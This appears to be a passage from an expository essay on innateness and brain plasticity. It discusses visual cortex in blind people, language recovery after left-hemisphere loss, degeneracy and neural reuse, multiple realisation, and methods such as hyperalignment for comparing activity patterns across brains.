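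Bradford Mahon and colleagues (2009) studied something closer to concepts. On the underside of sighted people's visual cortex, areas nearer the middle of the brain respond more to artefacts, and areas nearer the side respond more to animals. A common explanation is that animals and artefacts look different. But when Mahon and colleagues asked people to judge the sizes of things whose names they heard, they found the same arrangement in people blind from birth.

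Marina Bedny and colleagues (2009) studied reasoning about other people's beliefs and feelings. Blind people cannot see facial expressions or where someone is looking, and they have no first-hand knowledge of seeing. Yet they used the same brain regions as sighted people to think about minds.

A shared location in blind and sighted people is better evidence for nativism than the shared location of reading. Readers all learn from similar visual experience, whereas blind and sighted people have had very different experience, so it is harder to explain by general-purpose learning why they end up alike. But blind and sighted people also share a good deal of experience. Blind people hear cars go past and feel objects move across their skin. They learn about animals from conversation, and they constantly hear other people say what they think, want and can see. These studies therefore rule out visual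 experience as the source of the functions, but the source could still be experience of other kinds.

Some studies found that blind children do not pass standard tests of false belief until about age eight, much later than sighted children. Laurence and Margolis point out that these tests ask children direct questions, and that sighted infants seem to understand false beliefs much earlier in tests that measure where they look. Nobody had designed an equivalent test for blind infants. If the delay is real, being able to see people helps children learn about minds, though blind children eventually reach the same understanding.

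### The metamodal hypothesis

Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Roy Hamilton proposed the metamodal hypothesis in 2001 to explain how a brain area could keep its function while taking input from a different sense. On this hypothesis, the brain consists of systems that each perform a certain kind of computation and can accept input from any sense. Each system comes to use the sense that best suits its computation. An area that computes where things are will normally use vision, because vision gives the most precise information about location. Without vision, it uses the next best source. The name "visual cortex" is then misleading, because it describes the area's usual input rather than its computation.

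Results from deaf cats support the hypothesis for hearing too. Cats born deaf are unusually good at locating things they see. Stephen Lomber and colleagues temporarily switched off parts of these cats' auditory cortex by cooling them, and traced the advantage to an area that hearing cats use to locate sounds. Cooling showed that the advantage depended on this area, whereas a scan would have shown only that the area was active.

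Other experiments show that brain areas for one sense can come to respond to another, but they provide less evidence about function. Izraeli (2002) did the reverse of the ferret experiment, removing hamsters' eyes so that sounds came to activate visual parts of their brains. Sur reports that some cells in the auditory cortex of rewired hamsters respond to both light and sound.

### Language and arithmetic in visual cortex

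The metamodal hypothesis less easily explains other things that visual cortex does in blind people. In 2011 Bedny and colleagues scanned people born blind while they listened to speech. Parts of their left visual cortex responded more to sentences than to lists of words or grammatical nonsense, as the brain's usual language areas do. Speech also activates visual cortex in blind children by about the age of four. In 2016 Shipra Kanjlia and colleagues found that other parts of visual cortex became more active as blind people solved harder equations.

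Some evidence suggests that this activity matters and isn't just a side effect. Amir Amedi and colleagues reported in 2004 that magnetic pulses over the visual cortex made blind people worse at thinking of a verb to go with a noun. Their mistakes were mostly about meaning. The same pulses did not affect sighted people's performance.

It is hard to name a computation that early visual cortex performs on images and that would also suit grammar or equations. A description as abstract as "finding structure" can make the hypothesis fit, but the hypothesis then doesn't predict much. Bedny concludes that human cortex is "pluripotent" at birth, meaning that one area can take on very different cognitive functions depending on the input it receives.

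Yet the functions that visual cortex takes on in blind people do not seem to be random. Language tends to use visual areas in the left hemisphere, the same side as the usual language areas, much as the word area in readers tends to be on that side. Connections between the visual cortex and the frontal and language areas would explain this. If those connections exist at birth, even this surprising change of function follows wiring that was already in place.

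### The argument from neural wiring

Laurence and Margolis use the evidence about function in their main argument for nativism, the argument from neural wiring. They mean it as an inference to the best explanation:

1. Much of the brain's structure develops without any experience.
2. Many areas keep their function even when the sense that normally supplies them is missing.
3. The brain often can't make up for early damage to a particular area, despite years of opportunity.
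4. Nor can it make up for some genetic disorders that affect particular abilities.
5. So plasticity is highly constrained. The brain can change, but only in certain ways.
6. The best explanation is that the brain is innately divided into systems that specialise in particular kinds of information.

The evidence for the first step comes from mice that Matthijs Verhage and colleagues (2000) bred to release no neurotransmitter, the chemical that neurons use to signal to each other across synapses. Experience could not have affected these brains through the usual signals. At birth, they still looked remarkably like those of normal littermates. The neurons had migrated to the right regions, the cortex had its layers, and the main bundles of fibres ran to the right places. The mice then died because they could not breathe without working synapses.

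This is strong evidence that the brain's large-scale layout does not depend on learning. But *Rethinking Innateness* also allows for innate layers and pathways, which it classes as architecture. The mouse experiments can't show whether the circuits would have represented anything, because the circuits never worked. Dániel Barabási and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by raising zebrafish in a drug that silenced their neurons. Once the drug had washed out, the fish followed moving patterns correctly 75 to 90% of the time. So evolution can supply working circuits for a visual task, as well as their layout. Zebrafish have no cortex like ours, though, and following a moving pattern doesn't require concepts.

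For the third step, Laurence and Margolis rely on Adam, whose brain damage on his first day of life left him without knowledge of living things. For the fourth, they discuss Edward's trouble with faces and two conditions that affect more abstract abilities. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, have great difficulty using the shape of a room to work out which way they are facing, but recognise faces relatively well. Laurence and Margolis discuss autism because of the difficulty autistic people have in reasoning about other people's beliefs.

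Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues (1985) showed children a scene in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. When asked where Sally would look for the marble, preschoolers and children with Down's syndrome generally said the basket, but most of the autistic children said the box. In 1992 Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss compared beliefs with photographs, which can also be out of date if someone moves the object after taking the picture. Autistic children who failed the belief task could say what an out-of-date photograph would show, while other children found the photographs harder than the beliefs. The autistic children's difficulty was therefore not with representations in general.

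Genetic disorders are weaker evidence than they first seem, because a small early difference can grow over years of development. An infant who pays less attention to people has fewer chances to learn about their minds, even if the infant's learning system is general-purpose. Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who studied Williams syndrome for many years, argued that people with the syndrome can get normal scores on face tests by processing faces in an unusual way. A spared ability may therefore not be evidence of an intact system.

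### Innate connections without innately different areas

Alessio Plebe and Marco Mazzone (2016), in *Neural plasticity and concepts ontogeny*, accept much of this evidence but dispute the last step. They agree that the brain's connections are innately constrained, and note that both nativists and their opponents now believe this. But they find little support for the claim that cortical areas differ innately in any other way. In their view, the cortex is made up of many copies of much the same computational unit, and each copy learns from its input by the same rule, regardless of its location.

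This account can explain preserved function in blind people. If hMT+ has innate connections to areas that control movements of the eyes and body, and animals and artefacts activate different areas elsewhere in the brain, general-purpose tissue would learn different things in different places, whether its input came from sight or sound. The account can also explain why visual cortex takes on language, which is harder to explain if each area has its own innate computation.

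The preserved functions are therefore much stronger evidence against the idea that any cortex can do anything than against Plebe and Mazzone's view. To use made-up numbers, suppose we would find a preserved function 80% of the time if areas were innately specialised, 70% of the time if they differed only in their innate connections, and 10% of the time if they did not differ at all.

*specialised areas against uniform cortex: 0.80 / 0.10 = 8*

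*specialised areas against innate connections only: 0.80 / 0.70 ≈ 1.14*

Laurence and Margolis mostly argue against the view that the cortex is uniform, and they have a good case. The same findings do little to favour their position over Plebe and Mazzone's.

Direct evidence about cortical tissue is mixed. In *Patterning and Plasticity of the Cerebral Cortex*, Sur and Rubenstein describe two hypotheses that emerged from research before 1990. The "protomap" hypothesis holds that cells carry instructions for their future area from the time they form. The "protocortex" hypothesis holds that the cortex starts out much the same everywhere and incoming fibres make its areas differ. Sur's later review partly supports both. Several genes are active in some areas and not others before fibres arrive from the thalamus, and some of these differences appear even if the fibres never arrive.

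Transplants in rats show when cortical tissue becomes committed. Tissue moved from the back of the cortex to the front on the twelfth day of gestation can grow connections to the spinal cord, as frontal tissue does. By the fourteenth day it has lost this ability and connects to the midbrain, as it would have in its original place. So cortical tissue differs from place to place well before birth, but the transplants show this only for its connections, which Plebe and Mazzone already accept are innate.

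Whether their view counts as nativist depends on how specific the connections are. Connections that only carry signals from the eyes would help a child learn about anything visible. A connection that gave one area privileged access to signals about other people, and so led it to learn about minds in any normal childhood, would amount to an innate special-purpose learning system. The specialisation would belong to the network rather than the tissue, which is compatible with organism nativism.

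### Doubts about reorganisation

In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer revisit the classic studies of amputation, stroke, blindness and rewiring, and conclude that no area of the cortex acquires a function unrelated to its original one. They think that, even early in development, an injury or the loss of a sense strengthens abilities that were already there.

Part of their case concerns brain maps, many of which label each patch of cortex with whatever activates it most. Suppose a patch responds to the hand with a strength of 10 and to the lips with a strength of 3. The map labels it "hand". If the person loses the hand, the response to the hand falls to 0 and the map labels the patch "lips". The lips have not taken over the patch, because its response to them is still 3.

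A 2025 study by Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues supports them on amputation. The team scanned three adults before they lost an arm and followed them for up to five years afterwards. When the participants tried to move their missing fingers, activity in the hand area closely resembled activity from before the amputation, and the lip area had not expanded into it. Earlier studies had mostly compared amputees with other people, so they could not show that each person's map had stayed the same. But the study followed only three people, all adults with fully formed maps, so it can't settle what happens in a newborn.

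The rewired ferrets are harder to explain in this way, because striped patterns activated their auditory cortex but not that of normal ferrets. Makin and Krakauer can still say that auditory cortex already had the computational capacity to process the patterns, which is close to Pinker's explanation. To explain language processing in blind people's visual cortex, they need some existing capacity or connection that sighted people share. There is some evidence of one, since Anna Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues reported in 2023 that speech also activates the primary visual cortex of sighted people.

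Mengyu Tian, Bedny and colleagues looked for such connections in newborns by comparing correlations in activity between brain regions in 475 infants, 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults. In sighted adults, visual areas are more closely linked to the areas for hearing, touch and movement than to the prefrontal cortex, which is important for reasoning and planning. In blind adults, the reverse is true. The infants' secondary visual areas resembled those of the blind adults, so vision may change these links, and blind people may keep the arrangement that everyone starts with. Blindness also has some effect, because the blind adults' links to the frontal lobes were stronger in one hemisphere and the infants' were not. These early links could explain how language reaches the visual cortex, but they don't show whether the tissue was already suited to processing language or became suited to it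 through the signals it received.

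## Language after the loss of a hemisphere, and other functions with more than one neural basis

In blind people, visual cortex can take on language while the usual language areas keep working, but some children have to learn language without those areas. In most adults, producing and understanding sentences depends mainly on the left hemisphere, and severe damage to it usually causes lasting aphasia (loss of language). Young children often recover far better, and some speak well with only a right hemisphere. These cases show that language can have more than one neural basis, though it is less clear how different those bases are.

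### EB's right hemisphere

Surgeons removed the left hemisphere of an Italian boy, EB, when he was two and a half. He lost his language at first, but *Is a lone right hemisphere enough?* (Danelli, Cossu and colleagues, 2013) reports that he recovered it within two years, apart from some trouble finding words. Laurence and Margolis point out that his case is unusually clear because his illness affected only one hemisphere and did not involve epilepsy. Most children who need this operation have some damage on both sides.

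At 14, EB read and wrote real and made-up words as quickly and accurately as other people his age. His vocabulary was slightly behind, and he had difficulty reading loan words and with tasks involving homophones, which sound the same but are spelled differently. Italian spelling is so regular that a reader can sound out almost any native word, but sounding out doesn't work for many loan words and can't be used to distinguish homophones. EB therefore seems to have relied on sounding words out and been weaker at recognising them whole. Danelli and colleagues compare his reading to surface dyslexia, a disorder with the same pattern.

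Brain scans showed that he processed language in the right-hemisphere counterparts of most of the left-hemisphere areas that healthy people use. His frontal lobe was more active than other people's, which the researchers take as a sign that language took him more effort. But they found no response specific to reading in his right occipitotemporal cortex, where the mirror image of the word area would be. This fits his particular trouble with loan words and homophones, because reading them normally depends on the word area.

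Children who have the operation later seem to recover less completely. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) summarises a French study of six children who had their left hemisphere disconnected between the ages of four and eight. Their verbal comprehension eventually returned to normal, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing statements. Age may not be the only reason, since these children had epilepsy and four had aphasia before the operation.

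### Strokes around the time of birth

Unlike EB, who already had some language, the 15 people whom Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022) studied in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke* had a left-hemisphere stroke around birth, before they could speak or understand a word. The researchers tested them at ages 9 to 26 and compared them with 12 healthy siblings. Each stroke had damaged at least a third of the cortex that the left middle cerebral artery supplies, which includes the usual language areas.

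Participants in the scanner heard sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" and pressed a button if the sentence was true. They also heard the sentences played backwards and pressed the button when they heard a beep. Subtracting the second set of scans from the first removes most of the activity due to hearing sounds and pressing buttons. All 12 siblings used mainly the left hemisphere to understand the sentences. Of the 15 stroke participants, 14 used mainly the right hemisphere, in frontal and temporal regions that mirror Broca's and Wernicke's areas. The other participant had one of the two smallest strokes.

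The location of the stroke within the left hemisphere made little difference. Even in participants who had lost only the front or only the back of the language territory, and still had tissue on the left that looked healthy enough to use, the whole network usually developed on the right. The network does split in some children with epilepsy, with language activity in the left temporal lobe and the right frontal lobe. Newport, Landau and colleagues, in *Revisiting Lenneberg's Hypotheses About Early Developmental Plasticity*, know of no other well-documented arrangement. However early the damage, language seems to end up in the usual areas, their mirror images or a mixture of the two.

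The stroke participants did about as well as their siblings on tests of grammar, including passives and sentences with one clause inside another. The only reliable difference was on a very easy comprehension test, where they scored 98% and their siblings 99.7%. But the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a modest deficit. By a rough calculation, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was larger than about 1.1 standard deviations. Many of the stroke participants also had mild problems with processing speed and short-term memory, and the researchers chose tests that would put little strain on either.

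These results also come from people who were healthy apart from the stroke, as Newport's team excluded those with complications such as uncontrolled seizures. *Against cortical reorganisation*, the sceptical review by Makin and Krakauer, stresses that recovery from perinatal stroke is often poor and that most patients have lifelong disabilities. The team's study is good evidence of what a healthy right hemisphere can do, but not of how children usually fare after a stroke.

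The right hemisphere normally has a language job of its own, which is to recognise emotion in a speaker's voice. The researchers tested this with sentences such as "Dad made pot roast for dinner", spoken in a happy, sad or angry voice. The stroke participants were right 91% of the time and their siblings 93%, which is not a reliable difference. Both groups relied mainly on the right hemisphere. The team could therefore ask how far the areas for emotion and for sentences overlapped, using a measure called the Dice coefficient:

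*overlap = 2 × (area active in both tasks) / (area active in task 1 + area active in task 2)*

The overlap measure is 0 if the two areas are separate and 1 if they are identical. When the researchers flipped the siblings' sentence areas over to the right side, those areas overlapped considerably with the siblings' emotion areas. In the stroke participants, who processed both sentences and emotion on the right, the two areas overlapped significantly less. The networks for sentences and emotion had divided up the available space, so the sentence network had not simply moved to the mirror-image position.

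### A woman without a left temporal lobe

EG, a volunteer in studies at MIT, grew up without a left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke before or around birth. She found out at 25, from a brain scan during treatment for depression. Health professionals have told her that her vocabulary should be no better than a fifth-grader's, but she has a postgraduate degree, learned Russian well enough to dream in it, and has a verbal IQ higher than about 98% of people's. She asks readers to call her brain "atypical" rather than abnormal. Her one complaint about her language is that she is a terrible speller. The possible parallel with EB's difficulties is intriguing, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

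In *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language*, Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues (2022) scanned her at 54 and again at 57 while she read sentences and lists of made-up words. As expected, her right hemisphere had a full language network, which responded to sentences at least as strongly as the left-hemisphere network did in a large control group.

EG's left frontal lobe was intact and responded normally to hard arithmetic problems, but it did not respond more to sentences than to made-up words in either session. In most people, the frontal lobe of the less dominant hemisphere responds somewhat more to sentences. Tuckute and colleagues conclude that frontal language areas do not develop without temporal language areas in the same hemisphere.

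This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. A few control participants also had no frontal language response in their less dominant hemisphere, despite having a temporal lobe there. According to one of the study's statistical tests, about one control in 19 would be at least as unusual as EG was in the first session, and about one in 67 at least as unusual as she was in the second. Her left frontal lobe might therefore have played no part in language processing even without the stroke.

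### What the mirror image shows

Laurence and Margolis argue that if any part of the cortex could do any job, EB's language areas should have been scattered unpredictably. The areas instead mirror the usual ones, so Laurence and Margolis conclude that the two hemispheres must have a good deal of potentially redundant function, and that his recovery is an example of constrained plasticity. The argument counts against a completely uniform cortex. Whether it supports innate language areas is less clear, because the mirroring has several possible explanations. Development might follow a fixed plan that gives each area its own innate role in language, and either hemisphere might be able to carry out that plan. Both hemispheres might handle language at first, so that a child who loses the left can still use the right. Or the hemispheres might have similar wiring, so that tissue in matching places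 receives similar signals and learns similar things.

Newport and her colleagues favour something close to a spare copy. Young children's language activity is more evenly divided between the hemispheres than adults', and they suggest that early damage preserves and strengthens the right hemisphere's existing language activity. *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists in the Right Hemisphere of the Mature Brain* reports weak responses in healthy adults in the areas that mirror the main language centres, so some of this early activity seems to survive. Tuckute and colleagues add that people born without the corpus callosum, the main connection between the hemispheres, also respond to language on both sides, so the right hemisphere doesn't need that connection to acquire its language areas.

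A spare copy explains why children recover better than adults, but not why the areas have this layout in either hemisphere. At least in the stroke participants, the copy must be a spare capacity to learn language, because they had not yet learned any language that the right hemisphere could have copied. EB may have had some language in his right hemisphere by the time of his operation, but his initial aphasia suggests that it was not enough for him to speak.

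In the stroke participants, sentence processing and vocal emotion occupy separate areas, which favours similar wiring over a rigid plan. A plan that assigned sentence processing to particular places would make it overlap with vocal emotion, whereas networks that compete as they learn would be expected to separate. If EG's left frontal lobe doesn't respond to language because her temporal lobe is missing, that also suggests that an area's function depends on its connections. *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children with Perinatal Arterial Ischemic Stroke Predict Language Production* reports that, after strokes on the left, children had better language if one of the main language pathways was stronger on the right. This is a correlation, so it can't show whether the pathway improved the children's language or their use of language strengthened the pathway.

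A girl born without a left hemisphere provides evidence on the other side. Each half of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, mainly exchanges signals with the opposite hemisphere, so the right half of hers had no left hemisphere to exchange signals with. *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs* reports that this half still responded to stories in much the same spatial pattern as in other people, with a correlation of 0.72. Either this tissue has some language layout of its own, or it gets the relevant signals by another route. The scans compared stories with a resting baseline, so some of the match could reflect responses to sound in general.

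Newport and colleagues note that signed languages use these same areas, so being close to the areas for hearing and speech can't be all that makes them suitable for language. Something more specific to language, in their wiring or tissue, may also matter. But the move to mirror-image areas isn't by itself evidence of this, because reading, which has no innate plan, can move in the same way. When a child loses the usual reading area, the matching region on the right can take over.

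### How to detect degeneracy

Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different parts can do the same job. The genetic code is a standard example, because six triplets of letters specify the amino acid leucine. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy is found at every level of biology. They distinguished it from redundancy, in which the duplicate parts are identical, as with a spare tyre. The right hemisphere's language network falls between the two, since it closely resembles the left's but is not an exact copy.

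Degeneracy is hard to detect with the usual methods. Suppose either of two routes through the brain, A or B, is enough for some task.

| Damage | Can the person do the task? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Route A only | Yes, using B |
| Route B only | Yes, using A |
| Both routes | No |

If either of two brain areas, A or B, can support a task, a researcher who studied only patients with damage to A would conclude that A has nothing to do with the task, and would draw the same conclusion about B from patients with damage to B. If healthy people use both areas, or some use A and others use B, their average brain scan will show activity in both, which makes it look as if the task needs both. Patients who have lost both areas would show that the task needs at least one of them, but such patients will be rare. If one stroke in ten destroyed A and one in ten independently destroyed B, only one in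 a hundred would destroy both.

Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed in 2002 that researchers should scan patients who can still do a task after damage to an area that normally takes part in it. The areas active in such a patient include a set that is enough for the task. Mohamed Seghier, Price and colleagues used this strategy in 2014 with a patient who spoke remarkably well despite damage to the left putamen, a deep brain structure important for producing speech.

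1. They scanned the patient and found unusually high activity in the left premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements.
2. They looked for the same pathway in 24 healthy people. Those who relied less on the putamen relied more on the premotor cortex, so the alternative route existed before any damage.
3. They then examined other patients, and found that those with damage to both areas were worse at reading aloud and naming pictures than those with damage to only one.

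The last step matters most, because the first two could be explained by premotor activity that does nothing useful. The patients with damage to both areas had not lost speech entirely, so there may be further routes, or the damage may have been incomplete.

Reading has alternative routes too. In 2012 Seghier, Price and colleagues described a patient who could read short, familiar words despite extensive damage to the region that contains the word area. The signals seemed to go through part of the left temporal lobe instead. Among 29 healthy readers, the connections along this route were strongest in those with the weakest connections through the usual region. However, the patient read long words slowly, so the alternative route did not fully replace the usual one.

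### Neural reuse and changing coalitions

A single brain region can also serve several functions, which the philosopher Michael Anderson calls neural reuse. In 2010 he reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments from 11 task domains, including vision, emotion, language, mathematics and reasoning, and found that a typical region of cortex was active in nine of the domains. Large regions will include more kinds of activity, but when he divided the cortex into nearly a thousand smaller pieces, a typical piece was still active in about four.

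Anderson concludes that coalitions of regions carry out functions. A region makes much the same basic contribution each time, but works with different regions in different tasks. Suppose that language and music both use regions A, B, C and D. Language might connect A to B, B to C and C to D, while music connects A to C, A to D and B to D. The Dice coefficient is then 1 for the regions, because language and music share all of them, and 0 for the connections, because they share none. Anderson found a less extreme version of this pattern, in which different domains shared many regions but combined them differently.

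His count of domains probably exaggerates how versatile regions are, since a single activation is enough to put a domain on the list. Suppose that 90% of a region's activations come from language tasks and 1% from each of the other ten domains. By counting, this region is as versatile as any region could be. In 2013 Anderson and two colleagues used a measure of diversity that depends on how evenly the activations are spread. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of activations from domain *i*, and there are *n* domains, a measure of this kind is

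*diversity = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub> / log n*

A region's diversity score is 1 if its activations are spread evenly across domains and 0 if they all come from one domain. The imaginary language region scores only 0.23. The researchers found that diversity varied considerably across the brain, so some regions are much more specialised than others.

Averaging across people causes a further problem, because language areas and their neighbours are in slightly different places in different brains. If researchers line up many brains and average them, one person's language area will coincide with another's working memory area, and the average region will seem to serve both functions. Laurence and Margolis cite a 2011 study by Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, who located language areas separately in each person and found that these areas responded to language but hardly at all to mental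 arithmetic or working memory. Broca's area, one of Anderson's favourite examples of reuse, may contain adjacent specialised patches.

Fedorenko's results limit how widely Anderson's account applies but don't refute it. A region that responds only to language can still be part of a coalition, and EG's left frontal lobe may show what happens when such a region develops without the one it normally works with. The stroke participants also suggest that only certain regions can form a coalition. If any regions could, the healthy tissue remaining in the left hemisphere should often have begun working with regions in the right.

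### Does one function really have different realisations?

Philosophers took up the idea that one function can have several physical bases long before there were brain scanners. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that if pain were a particular physical state of the brain, then humans, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in that same state when they are in pain. He thought this very unlikely, so he identified pain with a functional role, roughly what causes it and what it makes the animal do. Fodor generalised the argument in 1974, noting that a law of economics can apply to monetary exchanges involving coins, cheques or strings of shells, although these have nothing physical in common. He and Ned Block had also appealed to the brain's plasticity, citing Karl Lashley's view that many different brain structures could serve the same psychological function. Someone who accepted that view would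 expect EB to be a textbook case of multiple realisation.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that Putnam's argument depends on describing mental states more broadly than brains. If we describe pain broadly enough to cover humans and octopuses, but describe brains in enough detail to tell any two apart, we will find one function with many realisations. If we describe both broadly, humans and other mammals often have the same kind of brain area for the same kind of job, which is why neuroscientists can use monkeys to map the human visual system. If we describe both in detail, the functions differ as well as the brains.

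Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro developed this objection in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They accept that multiple realisation is possible, but think that genuine examples are rarer than most philosophers assume. For them, two things count as an example only if they do the same job in relevantly different ways. A corkscrew and a device that pumps air under the cork qualify, but a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one do not, because the metal does not affect how they remove the cork. They also require that the physical differences do not merely correspond to small differences in the job.

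By this standard, the stroke participants are probably not an example. As far as their scans show, their right hemisphere processes sentences in much the way the left usually does, so the difference is more like that between two corkscrews that turn in opposite directions. EB's brain is more unusual, because his scans showed no response specific to reading. But his reading differs too, so Polger and Shapiro could say that he has a different function with a different basis. They could say the same of the two reading routes, since the patient who used the alternative route struggled with long words.

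This strategy becomes too easy if the critic can always redescribe the function. No two people read in exactly the same way, so a fine enough description will match every difference between brains to some difference in reading, and the claim that each function has only one realisation becomes nearly trivial. Carrie Figdor argued in 2010 that degeneracy research offers a better approach, because neuroscientists decide what counts as the same function for scientific reasons, before they know how many systems perform it.

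The circuit that moves food through a crab's stomach is a harder case for the critics. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of it, varying the properties of the cells and the strengths of their connections. Very different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms, so the differences in how the circuits worked had no matching difference in the rhythm. But all the versions still have the same three cells wired in the same way, so even here, whether the rhythm has more than one neural basis depends partly on how finely we describe the circuit.

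### What several neural bases imply about innateness

Samuels said that nativists can't be committed to particular tissue because they accept multiple realisation. Organism nativism needs only the weaker claim that a given kind of circuit can develop in more than one place, so it doesn't depend on his reason, which Polger and Shapiro's view may undermine. The children with strokes make the weaker claim hard to deny. How a child came to have the circuit on the right doesn't depend on whether it counts as a different realisation or as the same one in a new location.

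A function with several neural bases could also be either innate or learned. Crabs presumably don't learn to work their stomachs, yet many different settings of the circuit that controls them would do. Reading is learned, and it has at least two routes. An innate process might build alternative routes as a safeguard, or might tolerate variation because any of the results is good enough. Learners might find different ways to do the same task, depending on their practice and on the brains they started with. Having more than one neural basis is therefore about as likely for an innate function as for a learned one, so this fact alone should barely change the odds that a function is innate.

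A limit on the available coalitions could be more informative. Language seems able to use only two sets of areas, and the most direct way to test this is to study people who have lost both, which is also how degeneracy is revealed. If a child with early damage to the language areas on both sides learned to speak normally using other cortex, that would be strong evidence against an innate learning system that only those areas can house. If the child learned everything else but never acquired language, Laurence and Margolis would have a better case than EB gives them. Even then, as with Adam's knowledge of living things, the lost tissue might have supplied a kind of processing that language needs without being specialised for language.

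## The same concept, different activity patterns in different people

Children who lose the usual language areas develop similar ones on the other side of the brain, so people's brains can still be similar at the level of regions. Activity within a region can differ much more between people. When two people think of a hammer, the same part of the cortex may become active, but the most active spots within it may differ. Anyone who thinks a concept is innate only if its activity pattern is the same in everyone needs to know how similar these patterns are across people and whether that similarity has anything to do with innateness.

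### Predicting one person's patterns from other people's

In *Using fMRI Brain Activation to Identify Cognitive States*, Shinkareva, Mason and colleagues (2008) tested how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. The team, which included Tom Mitchell and Marcel Just, showed 12 people line drawings of five tools and five dwellings, such as a drill and an igloo. Before the scan, participants chose properties of each object to think about, such as "cold", "knights" and "stone" for a castle, and the researchers did not try to make these choices consistent between people.

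The researchers trained one classifier on some of a participant's scans and tested it on the same participant's other scans. They trained a second classifier only on the other 11 people's scans. The first distinguished tools from dwellings correctly 87% of the time and the second 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual objects were harder to identify. Classifiers identified them reliably for 11 of the 12 participants when trained on the participant's own scans, but for only eight when trained on other people's.

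People therefore share much of the pattern, at least at this resolution. Each voxel was several millimetres across and contained a great many neurons, and the most informative voxels were in similar places only at the scale of the brain's folds. Other studies find a wider gap. *Shared visual categories, individual neural representations* reports that classifiers trained on one scanning session were right 65.5% of the time on the same person's next session, but only 42.2% of the time when trained on matching locations in other people's brains.

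### Aligning brains by function

Matching brains by anatomy assumes that the same spot does the same job in everyone. Gordon and Nelson (2021), in *Three types of individual variation in brain networks*, describe an exception in Nelson's own brain. One small memory network usually has a node on the inner surface of the brain, towards the back. His is about 30 mm away, on the outer side, and part of another network has expanded into the gap. Errors in lining up the scans are about 1 mm in most people, so they can't explain the difference. A researcher who looked for the node in its usual place would wrongly conclude that the network was weakly connected.

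A simplified example shows how this can mislead a classifier. Suppose two brains have only two voxels each. The numbers below show how much each voxel's activity changes from rest when the person thinks of something, with negative numbers for decreases.

| | Dog | Cat | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain A | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Brain B | (0, 4) | (−1, 4) | (0, 0) |

The two dog patterns are orthogonal, or at right angles, because 4 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0. Suppose a classifier gives each of B's patterns the label of the nearest of A's patterns. B's dog pattern is about 5.7 units from A's dog, 5 from A's cat and 4 from A's hammer, so the classifier labels it "hammer". It makes the same mistake with B's cat.

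James Haxby and colleagues introduced a solution in 2011, which they called hyperalignment:

1. People watch the same film in the scanner.
2. For each brain, a computer finds the rotation that best matches its responses to the film with other people's.
3. The researchers apply that rotation to new data, such as responses to pictures of faces and objects.

In the example, a quarter turn clockwise moves B's dog from (0, 4) to (4, 0) and B's cat from (−1, 4) to (4, 1), exactly where A has them. In Haxby's experiments, classifiers trained on other people's brain activity did about as well after hyperalignment as classifiers trained on the person's own. The classifiers trained on other people's activity did much worse with anatomical matching.

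*Representational geometry, not topography, best characterizes human neural activity* (Petre, Lindquist and Wager, 2024) compared hyperalignment with a method that only stretches and shifts the brain's map. The stretching method worked better in areas that handle a single sense, and hyperalignment worked better in areas that combine information from several. So in sensory cortex people's maps seem to differ mainly by small distortions, but elsewhere they seem to differ in more complicated ways.

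### Comparing distances instead of patterns

A rotation does not change the distances between patterns, so it can match two brains perfectly only if those distances were already the same. Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced in 2008, compares the distances directly. Researchers measure the distance between every pair of patterns within one brain and then compare the results with those from another brain. In the example:

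*dog to cat: √(0² + 1²) = 1 in A, and √(1² + 0²) = 1 in B*

*dog to hammer: √(4² + 0²) = 4 in A, and √(0² + 4²) = 4 in B*

*cat to hammer: √(4² + 1²) ≈ 4.12 in A, and √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.12 in B*

In both brains, the activity pattern for dogs is close to the pattern for cats and far from the pattern for hammers. All three distances between these patterns match across the two brains, although the two dog patterns have nothing in common. The set of distances is called the representational geometry.

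Real brains show a weaker version of this. Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2025), in *Common representations underlie idiosyncratic neural topographies*, compared the brain responses of 207 pairs of unrelated people to 23 task conditions in each of 518 regions. In association cortex, which combines information from many sources, people's layouts were less alike than in sensory cortex, but their geometries were more alike. However, the tasks included moving, gambling and remembering pictures, so the distances in these geometries were between kinds of task, not concepts such as DOG and CAT.

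*Similar object shape representation encoded in the inferolateral occipitotemporal cortex* reports a test that bears more directly on concepts. In part of the left parietal lobe, the distances between activity patterns reflected how closely things were associated in meaning, and people blind from an early age did not differ reliably from sighted people. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

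The geometry of activity patterns also depends on the task. *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features* reports that when people judged objects' appearance, distances between activity patterns in a region that processes shape reflected how alike the objects looked. The distances did not reflect this when people judged facts such as whether an object occurs in nature. A claim of "the same geometry", like a claim of "the same neural basis", is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the region and the task.

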